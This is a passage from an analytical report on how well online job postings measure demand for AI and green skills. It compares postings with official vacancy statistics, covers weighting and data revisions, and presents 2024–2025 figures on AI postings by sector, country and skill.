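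In November 2025, Lightcast introduced a new model for tagging skills in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch text, and told users to expect shifts in the data. A change in tagging alters the number of postings counted as AI postings even if the advertisements stay the same, so measuring them as a share of all postings does not correct for it.

SEEK was more open about revising its index. In October 2025 it began including company listings, which are advertisements it reposts from other sources. SEEK (2025) recalculated the index back to 2016, charted annual growth with and without the listings to show that they made little difference, and warned readers not to compare the new figures with those in earlier reports.

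### One year, two editions

The AI Index shows how much such changes matter. Its 2025 and 2026 editions both use Lightcast data to give the AI share of US job postings in 2024 for 15 sectors, and the 2026 edition's figure is lower in every sector. The table compares growth from 2024 to 2025 calculated with each edition's 2024 figure.

| US sector | 2024, from 2025 edition | 2024, from 2026 edition | 2025 | Growth across editions | Growth within 2026 edition |
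|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 9.33% | 7.82% | 13.22% | 42% | 69% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 5.25% | 4.41% | 6.49% | 24% | 47% |
| Finance and insurance | 3.76% | 3.27% | 5.33% | 42% | 63% |
| Mining, oil and gas | 1.87% | 1.74% | 1.87% | 0% | 8% |
| Waste management and administrative support | 0.48% | 0.35% | 0.46% | −4% | 31% |

Comparing the 2024 figures in the 2025 edition with the newest figures in the 2026 edition would show no growth in mining and a decline in administrative support. For the whole country, it would show a rise from 1.79% to 2.56%, or 43%. National growth on a consistent basis was probably higher, because every sector's 2024 figure was lower in the 2026 edition.

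The longer skill list cannot explain the lower figures, because adding skills should increase the number of AI postings identified in 2024. The number of 2024 postings that list generative AI as a skill fell only slightly between editions, from 66,635 to 65,557. Lightcast may have added other postings to the total, removed AI tags from some postings or moved employers between sectors. In a footnote, Stanford HAI says counts may differ from earlier versions, repeats that yearly trends remain consistent and refers readers to Lightcast's notice about the January revision. But that notice does not list the United States, so it does not explain the American changes.

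Comparing country figures across editions gives stranger results. France's AI share appears to fall from 1.10% in 2024 to 0.99% in 2025, and shares in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands also appear to fall, although Stanford HAI reports that most countries reached new peaks in 2025. Spain's share appears to jump from 1.24% to 3.31%, and Chile's from 0.65% to 2.41%. All six countries advertise largely in languages covered by the new tagging model, so the model probably accounts for some of the differences. It can't account for all large changes, since Canada's share doubled across the editions and English was not among the languages affected. Taking both years from the 2026 edition, whose country series runs back to 2014, avoids this problem.

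Estimates for the same year can differ even when they use data from the same supplier, Lightcast. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) puts the AI share of Australian postings at 2.2% in 2025, while the newer edition of the AI Index puts it at 1.78%. The older edition of the AI Index put the share at 1.14% in 2024. Growth from that figure would be 93% using PwC's 2025 estimate, but 56% using the AI Index's.

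## How closely do postings match official labour statistics?

Postings and vacancies can match in total and in growth even when the mix of jobs differs. Suppose an electrical contractor posts one advertisement for four electricians, while a software company advertises one remote engineering job in four cities. There are five postings and five vacancies, but engineers account for 80% of the postings and only 20% of the vacancies. If both employers double their recruiting and their advertising the next year, the growth rates also match, and the shares stay the same.

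Comparisons with official statistics can test whether postings match the total number of vacancies, its movement over time, or its mix by occupation, industry and region. In the example, postings match the total and its movement perfectly, but their mix is badly wrong. A job board that carried 40% of all vacancies, drawn evenly from every kind of work, would understate the total but still give the right AI share.

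### Matching the total

Lightcast reports that the number of US jobs it captures online has averaged 99.1% of the JOLTS figure since 2013. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it concerns only the total. The average could also include large monthly errors, since 80% in half the months and 118% in the rest would average 99%. Lightcast acknowledges that its data may under-represent construction, food preparation and the arts, where employers often recruit offline. If its counts for those jobs are too low and the total still matches, its counts for some other jobs must be higher than the official ones.

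Single job boards cover much less. Turrell and colleagues found that the stock of advertisements on Reed equalled about 40% of the vacancies in the UK's official survey. For the US, *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) cites research that found the job board CareerBuilder represented 35% of vacancies in JOLTS.

In *Inferring job vacancies from online job advertisements*, Beręsewicz and Pater (2021) tried to estimate total vacancies from the advertisements that Cedefop collects in Europe. They found promising results for some countries and industries but concluded that the data could not yet provide a total.

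### Matching the movement

Most tests of whether postings and official statistics move together use a correlation, which is 1 when the two series rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Postings | Official series | Period | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed, UK | ONS Vacancy Survey | 2008–2016 | 0.93 |
| Lightcast, UK | ONS vacancies | Ten years | 0.87 |
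| JobCentre Plus, UK | ONS Vacancy Survey | Up to 2012 | 0.71 |
| Adzuna, Australia | Job Vacancies Survey | 2018–2022 | 0.65 |

The figures for Reed and JobCentre Plus come from Turrell and colleagues, and the second figure comes from Lightcast itself. Reed's postings matched the official statistics more closely than those of JobCentre Plus, the government's employment service, partly because JobCentre Plus did not always remove jobs that employers had filled or withdrawn. When Turrell and colleagues weighted the Reed data by industry, the correlation rose to 0.98, but this is weak evidence of a close match because the weights came from the same official survey.

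The most worrying mismatch is in Australia, where postings fell in 2019 although official vacancies did not, and recovered much more slowly than official vacancies after May 2020. *An algorithm for predicting job vacancies using online job postings in Australia* (Evans, Mason and colleagues, 2023) found this in about 8.5 million postings from Adzuna, a search engine that collects advertisements from thousands of sources. The recovery should have been easy to track, because official vacancies nearly quadrupled, from 124,500 in May 2020 to 475,000 in August 2022. Evans and colleagues suggest that Adzuna or its sources may have become better at removing duplicates, that large sites may have blocked scraping, or that recruiters may have posted fewer copies, none of which would reflect a change in demand.

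Evans and colleagues compared each of Adzuna's sources of job postings with the change in official vacancy figures over four quarters. Among sources with at least 100 postings a quarter, the large ones predicted the change no better than the small ones.

Indeed Hiring Lab compared its postings with official vacancies in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, the UK and the US, and found that the two moved closely together in most of these countries. Both fell sharply at the start of the pandemic and rebounded when economies reopened. This suggests that postings track large swings in hiring, but they could still miss a shift of one or two percentage points in demand for a particular skill.

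Postings can correlate perfectly with official vacancies and still give the wrong growth rate. Suppose official vacancies go from 100 to 110, 120 and 130, while postings go from 50 to 80, 110 and 140. The correlation is 1, but vacancies grew by 30% and postings by 180%. Something like this happens when employers move their advertising online, and changes in the price of advertising can have a similar effect. Turrell and colleagues cite research suggesting that changes in what US employers paid to post jobs may explain large gaps between JOLTS and an index of online advertisements.

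Researchers can check whether postings and official vacancies grow at the same rate by dividing postings by official vacancies in each period. If the ratio is constant, the growth rates match. The ratio varied for Reed and JobCentre Plus, so the share of vacancies each captured was changing. Dixon, Goggins and colleagues (2023), in *Occupational models from 42 million unstructured job postings*, likewise describe US posting counts as an imperfect proxy for the openings surveys report.

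### Choosing a reference for the mix

The occupational mix of postings matters most for AI and green jobs but is also the hardest to test. JOLTS and the UK survey do not record occupations, so researchers often compare postings with employment or with people who have recently changed jobs.

Employment is a poor stand-in for vacancies because some occupations have much higher turnover than others. Suppose a town has 100 waiters and 100 accountants, and each year 40 waiters and 10 accountants leave and need replacing. Waiters make up half of these workers but 80% of the vacancies. If 80% of the postings were for waiters, they would reflect vacancies accurately, but a comparison with employment would suggest that they heavily over-represented waiters.

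Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021) compared job postings with employment in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the UK and the US from 2010 to 2019 in their OECD study, *Burning Glass Technologies’ data use in policy-relevant analysis*. They concluded that the postings had good statistical properties and were especially useful for high-skill occupations and for jobs that employers tend to fill online. Postings are therefore probably more reliable for measuring demand for machine-learning engineers than for roofers.

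In 2024 the OECD published two further studies of Lightcast's data. One of them, *How well do online job postings match national sources* (Tsvetkova, D'Amico and colleagues, 2024), compared the postings with officially reported vacancies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. The two sources matched considerably better across large regions than across occupations or industries. A good regional match helps an analyst see where employers are recruiting, but it does little to validate an estimate of the share of postings that are for AI jobs, because a region can have the right total number of postings but too many for programmers.

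Vermeulen and Gutierrez Amaros (2024), in *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries*, made the same three comparisons for 2019 to 2022 in Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Spain and Sweden. They used records from labour agencies as well as official statistics, presumably because many countries lack current figures on labour demand by region, industry and occupation.

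### What the comparisons by occupation found

Job changes are a better reference than employment because they reflect turnover. The economist Marissa Hashizume compared about 11.5 million expired postings on NLx, the US job exchange, with 183.8 million job changes in the Current Population Survey in 2025. This monthly household survey is used to calculate the US unemployment rate. According to the LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity*, most of 22 occupational groups had a share of postings within two percentage points of their share of job changes.

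A gap of two percentage points can be nearly half of a typical group's share, because the average across the 22 groups is only about 4.5%. An occupation with 3% of postings and 1% of job changes would be within two points even though postings overstated its share threefold. The number of job changes is about three times the 63 million hires a year that JOLTS figures for July 2025 imply. The two surveys evidently measure different things, so the job changes are more useful for comparing shares than for judging totals.

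Indeed Hiring Lab compared each occupation's share of Indeed postings with its share of new hires. The correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 in the UK, Ireland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, but was only 0.65 in Italy and 0.53 in Spain. In those two countries a few occupations, such as sales and software development, made up a large part of the postings.

High correlations can also coexist with large errors. Lightcast reports a correlation of 0.97 between the occupational mix of its Australian postings and that of the country's labour force survey, but acknowledges that the postings over-represent professionals. *Adaptively selecting occupations to detect skill shortages from online job ads* (2019) shows that in 2018, professionals made up 39.5% of Australian postings in data from the same company, but 23.7% of employment. Managers had nearly the same share of both, at 13.3% and 12.5%.

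Napierala, Kvetan and Branka (2022) used a stricter test for the EU in *Assessing the representativeness of online job advertisements*. They estimated each occupation's share of recent hires from the labour force survey and checked whether its share of postings fell within the 95% confidence interval for that estimate. In every country except Estonia, postings over-represented high-skilled occupations and under-represented medium- and low-skilled ones. The test covered only the last quarter of 2020, when the pandemic was still disrupting hiring.

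Employers advertise nearly every kind of job online at least occasionally. Napierala and colleagues found that, on average, 95% of detailed occupations appeared at least once in the postings for each language. The figure was 69% for skilled farm and fishery workers. But an occupation counts even if it was advertised only once, so this measure cannot show whether postings represent occupations in the right proportions.

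### Which jobs postings over- and under-represent

The table compares each group's share of postings with its share of job changes or employment. The last column divides the first share by the second, so a figure above 1 means that postings over-represent the group relative to that measure.

| Country and group | Postings | Reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, computing and mathematics | 7% | 4% of job changes | 1.8 |
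| US, healthcare practitioners and technicians | 14% | 5% of job changes | 2.8 |
| US, construction and extraction | 2% | 6% of job changes | 0.3 |
| China, information and software | 13.0% | 1.7% of employment | 7.6 |
| China, leasing and business services | 13.2% | 2.7% of employment | 4.9 |
| China, finance | 3.2% | 1.5% of employment | 2.1 |
| China, transport and logistics | 1.4% | 5.0% of employment | 0.3 |
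| China, construction | 2.0% | 11.3% of employment | 0.2 |
| China, agriculture | 0.0% | 20.6% of employment | 0 |

The Chinese figures come from *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 752.6 million advertisements, collected from five recruitment sites between 2022 and mid-2026, with the 2020 census. Turnover and changes in the economy since 2020 probably explain some of the gaps, but they could hardly explain a ratio of 7.6 for software or the absence of a fifth of the workforce.

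The causes differ by occupation. The LMI Institute points out that builders often recruit informally, through union halls or subcontractors. Software jobs are often remote, so an employer may advertise one position in dozens of states. NLx removes many of these copies from its national figures, but counts for individual states can still be too high. Hospitals and clinics recruit heavily online, and more of them send their postings to NLx, so the excess of healthcare postings may be specific to NLx.

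Online job postings usually over-represent finance and under-represent construction, but Indeed's data are an exception. Using figures for 2018 to 2022, Indeed Hiring Lab found that its postings over-represented construction in all eight countries it examined and tended to under-represent finance, manufacturing and healthcare. This may be partly because Indeed assigned postings to industries using occupations and job titles, so a factory's advertisement for an electrician could count as construction. Even so, analysts cannot assume that every dataset follows the usual pattern.

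Napierala and colleagues found that postings in most European countries over-represented finance, administrative services, and professional, scientific and technical services, and under-represented public administration. The postings were mostly accurate for education, real estate, and hotels and restaurants. Reed's advertisements nearly matched official vacancies in professional services and in information and communication, but fell furthest short in manufacturing and public administration.

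Postings also over-represent cities. In China, the top two of six city tiers accounted for 54.8% of postings but 20.0% of employment. In the EU, postings over-represented capitals and industrial regions and under-represented rural ones. The good regional match that Tsvetkova and colleagues found is consistent with this, because their regions were large enough to contain both cities and countryside.

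### The effect on AI and green shares

An error in the mix changes the AI share if it affects occupations where AI postings are unusually common or rare. As before, m(k) is occupation k's share of postings and a(k) is its AI rate. If v(k) is its share of vacancies, then

error in the AI share = Σ [m(k) − v(k)] × a(k).

The same formula works for green jobs if a(k) is the share of the occupation's jobs that are green. The next table applies it to the US occupational shares, using job changes as a proxy for vacancies. The AI and low-carbon rates are invented, although the 4% for construction is close to the 3.8% that Saussay and colleagues found for that industry.

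| | Computing | Healthcare | Construction | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of postings | 7% | 14% | 2% | 77% | 100% |
| Share of job changes | 4% | 5% | 6% | 85% | 100% |
| AI rate | 25% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 3.0% by postings, 2.3% by job changes |
| Low-carbon rate | 0.5% | 0% | 4% | 1% | 0.89% by postings, 1.11% by job changes |

At these rates, postings overstate the AI share by about 30% and understate the low-carbon share by 20%. Most of the AI error comes from the surplus of computing postings. Most of the low-carbon error comes from the shortage of construction postings, and the surplus of healthcare postings adds to it.

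The undercount is probably larger under a broad definition of green work that includes farming, forestry and conservation, because these jobs are often rural and some are in the public sector. Indeed's postings could instead overcount green jobs, because they over-represent construction.

A constant error matters much less for measuring growth. If postings overstate the AI share by 30% every year, the growth rate is still correct. As Turrell and colleagues argue, errors that change over time cause the most problems. In the example, if American builders tripled their online job postings without wanting any more workers, the measured low-carbon share would rise by about 14% and the measured AI share would fall by about 4%.

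The calculation also assumes that jobs advertised online are as likely to need AI or green skills as other jobs in the same occupation. Official vacancy surveys cannot test this because none collects data on skills. A builder who recruits by word of mouth, for example, may be less likely to install heat pumps than a large contractor that advertises online. Correcting the occupational mix, which the next section covers, would not remove any error from such differences.

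### How good are the official figures?

Unlike any collection of postings, official surveys choose employers by a known random method, which lets statisticians estimate the likely error. For example, Australia's survey, to which more than 95% of employers respond, estimated 396,100 vacancies in November 2021, with a standard error of 11,200. If sampling was the only source of error, the true figure was probably between about 374,000 and 418,000.

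JOLTS is less precise for small industries because its sample of about 21,000 establishments has to cover the whole country outside farming. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), openings in wholesale trade rose by 34% in May 2026, fell by 27% in June and rose by 29% in July. Employers' plans probably did not change that much, so some of these swings are likely to be sampling noise. A posting series that did not show them could still be accurate.

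Response rates are another concern, since employers can choose whether to take part in JOLTS. Global Markets Investor, in *Most of the US job openings data is simply made up*, put the rate at about 33% in 2025. The title is wrong, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts for employers that do not reply and scales the results to match employment in a much larger survey. The Bureau also notes that response rates do not reliably indicate bias. If employers that ignore the survey have as many openings per worker as those that answer, the estimate can be accurate even at a 33% response rate. If firms with many openings are too busy to reply, the estimate will be too low. The Bureau has published JOLTS response rates, including rates for each industry, in its public database since March 2026 (*JOLTS response rates have been added to the online public database*, 2026).

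GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, warned that falling response rates put at risk the quality of both the main survey of employers and the household survey that supplied the job changes for the NLx comparison. But it found that the Bureau had met its precision targets from 2020 to 2025, although the Bureau relaxed one during the pandemic.

Official figures also arrive late and change after publication. The UK's survey has a delay of about 40 days and Australia's about six weeks. The US JOLTS figures for July 2026, published on 1 September, showed openings rising by 89,000 over the month, but the same release cut the June estimate by 177,000. An analyst who compared postings with the first June estimate could have mistaken an error in JOLTS for an error in the postings.

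New firms are hard for surveys to capture. New US establishments take about a year to appear on the list from which the Bureau draws its sample, so the Bureau uses a model to estimate their openings. Turrell and colleagues report that the UK survey also under-represents new firms, with an estimated error of up to 20,000 vacancies. An AI start-up or a new solar installer could be advertising online well before any official survey contacts it.

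European surveys are hard to compare with one another, let alone with postings. Napierala and colleagues note that France and Italy do not report a total number of vacancies. In Finland, large public bodies have trouble counting their vacancies because individual departments do the recruiting. The labour force survey can also miss an apprentice who becomes a regular employee at the same firm. Napierala and colleagues conclude that neither the surveys nor the postings can give a precise number of vacancies.

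Finally, some gaps arise because surveys and postings cover different jobs. JOLTS excludes jobs that employers intend to fill with outside contractors, consultants or temporary agency workers, but a company may still advertise online for a freelance AI consultant. JOLTS also excludes farms, whose advertisements can appear in posting datasets, so it cannot be used to measure how badly postings under-represent agriculture.

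## How far can weighting correct the biases?

Postings over-represent computing and under-represent construction, which tends to make the AI share too high and the green share too low. Analysts can correct for this by weighting, which means counting some postings more than others so that their mix matches an official total. Each posting in occupation k gets the weight

w(k) = occupation k's official share ÷ occupation k's share of postings.

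In this invented example, the official shares come from employment.

| | Computing | Construction | All other jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of postings | 20% | 3% | 77% | 100% |
| Share of employment | 5% | 7% | 88% | 100% |
| Weight | 0.25 | 2.33 | 1.14 | |
| AI rate | 20% | 0.2% | 1% | 4.8% unweighted, 1.9% weighted |
| Green rate | 0.2% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.6% unweighted, 0.9% weighted |

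Of 100,000 postings, 20,000 are for computing jobs, and 4,000 of those ask for AI skills. After weighting, the 4,000 count as 1,000, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in the AI share. The green share rises because each construction posting counts as more than two.

The weighted AI share simplifies to

Σ e(k) × a(k),

where e(k) is occupation k's share of employment and a(k) is its AI rate. Official statistics supply the mix of occupations, and postings supply only the AI rate within each one. Holding the mix fixed over time uses the same formula, but with weights taken from the postings themselves.

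Weighting can also change the measured growth rate. If the AI rate in computing doubled to 40% and the other rates stayed the same, the unweighted AI share would grow by 84% and the weighted share by 53%. An error in the occupational mix can therefore distort measured growth even if it stays constant.

Large weights also magnify mistakes. In a small region with 30 construction postings, one false green match would raise the construction green rate by 3.3 percentage points and the weighted total by 0.23 points, about a quarter of the true figure. And if an occupation has almost no postings, like farming in the Chinese data, there are too few to weight.

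### Employment or vacancies?

Employment weights reflect existing jobs, while vacancy weights reflect current recruiting. Suppose that computing accounts for 8% of vacancies in the example, construction for 10% and other jobs for 82%. With vacancy weights, the AI share is 2.4% and the green share is 1.0%, both higher than with employment weights. A government that wants to know how many people do AI work needs employment weights, but a college that wants to know what employers are recruiting for now needs vacancy weights.

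Saussay and colleagues weight their low-carbon estimate by employment, and Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021), in an OECD study, propose weights based on employment by occupation. Green and Lamby (2023), in *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, apply the same idea to AI. They combine AI rates from postings with employment from labour force surveys, and estimate that about 0.3% of workers in 2019 had the skills to develop and maintain AI systems.

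Employment weights can make a large difference or almost none. The low-carbon share of Saussay and colleagues' postings is about 0.9% with or without weighting. Weighting counts construction more and business specialists less, and both groups have many low-carbon jobs, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. The fossil-fuel share of the same postings rises from about 0.1% to about 0.3% after weighting.

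These estimates assume that new jobs resemble existing ones. If employers ask recruits for AI skills that their current staff lack, employment weights will overstate the number of people who work with AI. If current staff learn those skills on the job and employers don't advertise for them, the estimate could be too low.

Vacancy weights are harder to calculate because most vacancy surveys don't record occupations. Turrell and colleagues used industries instead. For industry i in month m, the weight of each Reed advertisement is

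vacancies in the official survey ÷ advertisements on Reed.

In manufacturing, if the survey shows 50,000 vacancies and Reed has 10,000 advertisements, each advertisement counts as five vacancies. This formula uses counts instead of shares, so it corrects the total as well as the mix of industries. The weights also change every month, which adjusts for employers moving their advertising online.

Industry weights only partly correct the mix of occupations. If building firms advertise online for accountants but find bricklayers through friends, a large weight for construction raises the count of accountants but not of bricklayers. Turrell and colleagues expect weighting by industry to reduce the occupational bias substantially, because industry and skill level are related, but they could not measure by how much.

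Because weighted data match their target by design, checking the AI or green share requires a separate source, such as the O*NET task measure.

### Differences within an occupation

Weighting assumes that jobs advertised online resemble other jobs in the same occupation. Suppose that half of the construction jobs in the example are at large contractors that advertise online, and that 6% of these jobs are green. The other half are at small builders that recruit by word of mouth, and 1% of their jobs are green. The true green rate in construction is then 3.5%, and the true green share of all employment is 0.7%. Weighting still gives 0.9%, which is further from the true share than the unweighted 0.6%, because every construction posting comes from a large contractor.

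If 10% of the small builders' jobs were green, the true share would instead be 1.0%. The postings would be identical in both cases, so they cannot show whether weighting corrects too much or too little.

Employers that advertise online differ from other employers. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* compares employers on Pracuj.pl, a Polish job board, with those that reported vacancies in Poland's official survey in 2018. Employers with at least 50 workers made up 43% of those on the job board but only 16% of those in the survey. Saussay and colleagues add that US postings over-represent growing firms and leave out self-employment, such as solar installers who work alone.

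Duplicates cause a similar problem. If every AI job in computing appeared twice and every other computing job once, the true AI rate in computing would be 11%, not 20%. The correct AI share would be 1.4%, but weighting would still give 1.9%.

Analysts can weight by firm size or region as well as occupation. This removes more of the bias, but it requires official figures for each combination and leaves fewer postings in each group.

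### Eurostat's combined estimates

Eurostat also combines postings with official surveys, but it takes the occupational mix of vacancies from the postings. Leythienne (2025), in *Online Job Advertisements as a complementary source for Job Vacancy Statistics*, sets out the method:

- **vacancies in occupation k** = total vacancies in the official survey × occupation k's share of online advertisements
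- **occupied posts in occupation k** = total occupied posts in the official survey × occupation k's share of employees in the labour force survey

These two figures give each occupation's vacancy rate.

Before adopting this method, Eurostat divided the number of advertisements by the number of employees, which gave a rate of 17.6% for "other sales workers", according to The Portugal News (2024). The combined method gives 6.1% for the same group in 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Which were the most demanded occupations in 2024?*, which reproduces Eurostat's release. The two rates are for different years, but most of the drop probably comes from scaling the advertisements to the survey total.

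The combined method corrects the total but not the mix. Suppose the country in the invented example has 100,000 vacancies and 3.9 million occupied posts.

| | Computing | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies, estimated from advertisements | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Occupied posts | 195,000 | 273,000 |
| Estimated vacancy rate | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| True vacancy rate, if the groups have 8% and 10% of vacancies | 3.9% | 3.5% |

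Employers would find construction jobs nearly as hard to fill as computing jobs, but the estimates would suggest a huge shortage in computing and almost none in construction.

Eurostat warns in its release that advertisements may over-represent IT professions and that healthcare workers and teachers rank too low or don't appear at all. Its method gave a vacancy rate of 6.9% for software developers and analysts in 2023, Cyprus Mail reported. If advertisements overstated these workers' share of vacancies by 50%, the true rate would be about 4.7%.

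To validate the data, Leythienne and Homa (2025), in *Covering gaps in job vacancy statistics using OJAs*, compared the numbers of advertisements and employees by occupation and found that occupations ranked in broadly the same order on both. They also found that the ranking of occupations by advertising rate was stable from 2019 to 2023, and that advertisements were distributed across countries much like official vacancies, with a few exceptions such as France. They concluded that shares of advertisements were usable but absolute numbers were not.

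Those tests cannot show that the shares are accurate. An occupation can have the right rank even if its share is twice what it should be, and a stable ranking may only mean that the bias is stable. A better test is possible in Poland, where employers report vacancies by occupation in an official survey.

The survey totals also have errors. The European Commission reports that response rates in 2023 ranged from 14.7% in Germany's voluntary postal survey to 98.7% in France, although Germany adjusts its results for non-response. Hungary's survey leaves out businesses with fewer than five employees, and Denmark's covers only the business economy. If a country's total is 10% too low, the estimated number of vacancies in every occupation will also be 10% too low.

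### Converting flows to stocks

Vacancy surveys count a stock, so analysts who want to match them first have to convert the flow of new advertisements. In a steady market,

stock = new advertisements per week × average number of weeks each job stays open.

Turrell and colleagues assumed that every job on Reed stayed open for six weeks. If construction jobs stayed open for only two, their estimate of the construction stock would be three times the true figure. This error would happen to offset part of the shortage of construction postings.

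US evidence suggests that vacancy durations differ between industries. Turrell and colleagues cite a series in which jobs in finance and professional services stayed open longer than those in construction and hospitality. The average across all jobs fell to two or three weeks in recessions and rose above four weeks in 2018, so assuming a fixed duration overstates the number of open vacancies in a recession.

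Turrell and colleagues compared their flow of new vacancies with the number of people leaving jobs in the UK's Labour Force Survey. In a steady market the two should be about equal, but departures were 1.3 times as high, even though the weighted stock of vacancies matched the official one. If every departure had created a vacancy, the same stock would mean that jobs stayed open for about 4.6 weeks instead of six. The comparison is only a rough check, because the period included a severe recession, when employers don't replace everyone who leaves.

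### Estimating what every source misses

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of what both of them miss. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose a public register lists 1,000 employers with vacancies, a job board lists 500, and 100 appear on both. The job board has found 10% of the employers on the register. If it finds 10% of all employers with vacancies, there must be 5,000 of them. In general,

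total = number on list A × number on list B ÷ number on both.

In the Polish study, Beręsewicz, Cherniaiev and Pater applied this method to Pracuj.pl and the register of the public employment offices. They first removed advertisements more than 30 days old, nearly three in ten of those on the register. In the first quarter of 2018, the register listed 12,118 employers and the job board 8,055, with 634 on both. The formula gives 12,118 × 8,055 ÷ 634, or about 154,000 employers with vacancies, nearly three times the official survey's estimate.

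The formula fails here because it assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an employer's chance of being on the other. Pracuj.pl charges a fee and attracts employers looking for professionals, while the register is free and has more low-paid jobs. Few employers use both, and the small overlap inflates the estimate. The researchers therefore built a model in which about 7% to 8% of employers always use exactly one of the two.

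| Employers with vacancies, 2018 | Official survey | Simple formula | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 54,700 | 154,000 | 73,500 |
| Second quarter | 56,100 | 132,500 | 63,400 |
| Third quarter | 50,800 | 127,200 | 63,700 |
| Fourth quarter | 44,100 | 99,700 | 49,100 |

The researchers conclude that the official survey misses some employers, and put the gap at 10% to 20%. Their own adjusted estimates are 11% to 35% higher than the survey's. The register provides separate evidence of an undercount. It held about 55,000 vacancies at the end of the first quarter, but the survey implied that employers had reported only about 35,000 to the employment offices.

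However, the adjusted model assumes that large employers with vacancies are as likely to be on the register as smaller ones. If the survey is right, 43% of large employers with vacancies were on it in the first quarter, compared with 19% of smaller ones. The model estimates that there are 18,900 large employers with vacancies, compared with 7,300 in the survey, which had a 94% response rate among large employers. In the researchers' simulations, the model was accurate when the two groups were similarly likely to be on the register, but its error grew as the difference increased.

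The method has other limits for measuring AI and green jobs. It estimates the number of employers with vacancies, not the number of vacancies or the skills they require. It would also be hard to apply to scraped datasets that copy from the same sites, because they would overlap too much and the formula would underestimate the total.

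## What do postings show about demand for AI skills?

US employers were asking for AI skills long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *The demand for AI skills in the labor market* (Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues, 2021) found that postings asking for these skills rose steeply between 2010 and 2019. The skills were most common in IT occupations, followed by engineering, science and management.

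In a 2022 study of US vacancies, Acemoglu and colleagues gave each establishment a higher exposure score if the jobs it advertised involved more tasks that AI could do, and tracked its postings up to 2018. Establishments with higher scores increased their AI postings more than others did, but cut their hiring for non-AI jobs. A bank with many clerks would fit this pattern if it started advertising for machine-learning engineers and stopped advertising for clerks.

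However, Acemoglu and colleagues found no link between AI exposure and employment or wages across whole industries and occupations, according to a summary by Federal Reserve Board economists Liu and Webber (2026) in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*. Both results can be right if there were too few exposed establishments to affect the totals, or if other employers hired the clerks.

### Countries, industries and states

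AI jobs made up 2.6% of US job postings in 2025, according to the Lightcast data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. California had 170,881 AI postings, or 17.2% of the national total, which implies about 995,000 AI postings nationwide.

| Country or territory | AI share of postings, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.7% |
| Hong Kong | 3.5% |
| Spain | 3.3% |
| Canada | 3.0% |
| United States | 2.6% |
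| United Kingdom | 1.9% |
| Germany | 1.1% |
| France | 1.0% |

Some of these gaps reflect real differences between economies. Singapore, for example, is a single city with a large finance industry. It is harder to believe that Spanish employers are three times as likely as French ones to ask for AI skills. Microsoft estimates, which Stanford HAI also reports, show that 44% of people in France and 42% in Spain were using AI in late 2025. Public use can differ from employers' demand, but Lightcast's recent changes to its Spanish data are another reason to doubt the gap.

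Within the United States, the AI share rose in every sector that Stanford HAI lists. The table shows some of them.

| US sector | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 7.8% | 13.2% | 69% |
| Manufacturing | 3.4% | 4.7% | 39% |
| Management of companies | 1.6% | 3.3% | 102% |
| Education | 2.0% | 2.4% | 19% |
| Real estate | 1.1% | 2.1% | 93% |
| Wholesale trade | 1.1% | 1.9% | 83% |
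| Transport and warehousing | 0.8% | 1.3% | 55% |

Growth rates make some of the smaller sectors look more important than they are. The AI share in real estate nearly doubled but gained only one percentage point, compared with 5.4 points in the information sector.

California, Texas and New York had about a third of US AI postings. California's share of the national total has fallen from more than 25% in 2012 to 17%. AI postings made up the largest share of all local postings in Washington, D.C. (6.2%), Delaware (4.4%) and California (4.3%), and the smallest in Wisconsin (1.3%). Texas had the second-largest number of AI postings, but they made up only 2.4% of all postings in the state, slightly below the national figure.

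AI postings are heavily concentrated among a small share of employers. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 1% of hiring firms accounted for almost 90% of US AI postings in 2025. By November, 5.7% of firms had posted at least one job that mentioned AI, up from 2% in 2018. Liu and Webber found a similar share, 5.5%, in Lightcast's data. The largest firms also post many of the non-AI jobs, which explains part of the concentration. Even so, a few big employers could noticeably change the national share of postings that mention AI by adding a standard sentence about AI to all their advertisements.

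### Which skills grew

General terms are still the most common. In 2025, employers asked for skills in Lightcast's broad "artificial intelligence" group in 1.7% of US postings, machine learning in 1.0% and generative AI in 0.4%. The fastest growth was in skills for building and running AI agents.

| Skill in US postings | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 65,557 | 138,188 | 111% |
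| Prompt engineering | 6,152 | 22,227 | 261% |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up documents before it answers) | 2,885 | 12,609 | 337% |
| Agentic AI | 151 | 16,541 | 10,854% |
| AI agents | 1,310 | 15,217 | 1,062% |
| ChatGPT | 5,535 | 14,376 | 160% |
| Conversational AI | 5,430 | 6,976 | 28% |

Stanford HAI also states that generative AI's share of AI postings fell by 5% and that ChatGPT's share fell too, but its own figures contradict this. The 138,188 postings that name generative AI are about 14% of all AI postings, while the chart behind the claim gives 63%. The chart's percentages appear to be shares of all mentions of generative AI skills, not of AI postings. No sector's AI share of postings much more than doubled, so AI postings almost certainly grew more slowly than those naming generative AI or ChatGPT. Employers therefore asked for ChatGPT more often, even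 as they began to ask for agents.

Python, the usual programming language for building AI models, appeared in 258,674 AI postings in 2025, nearly 30% more than in 2024. Those postings made up only about a quarter of all AI postings. Many of the rest are probably for jobs that involve using AI tools rather than building them.

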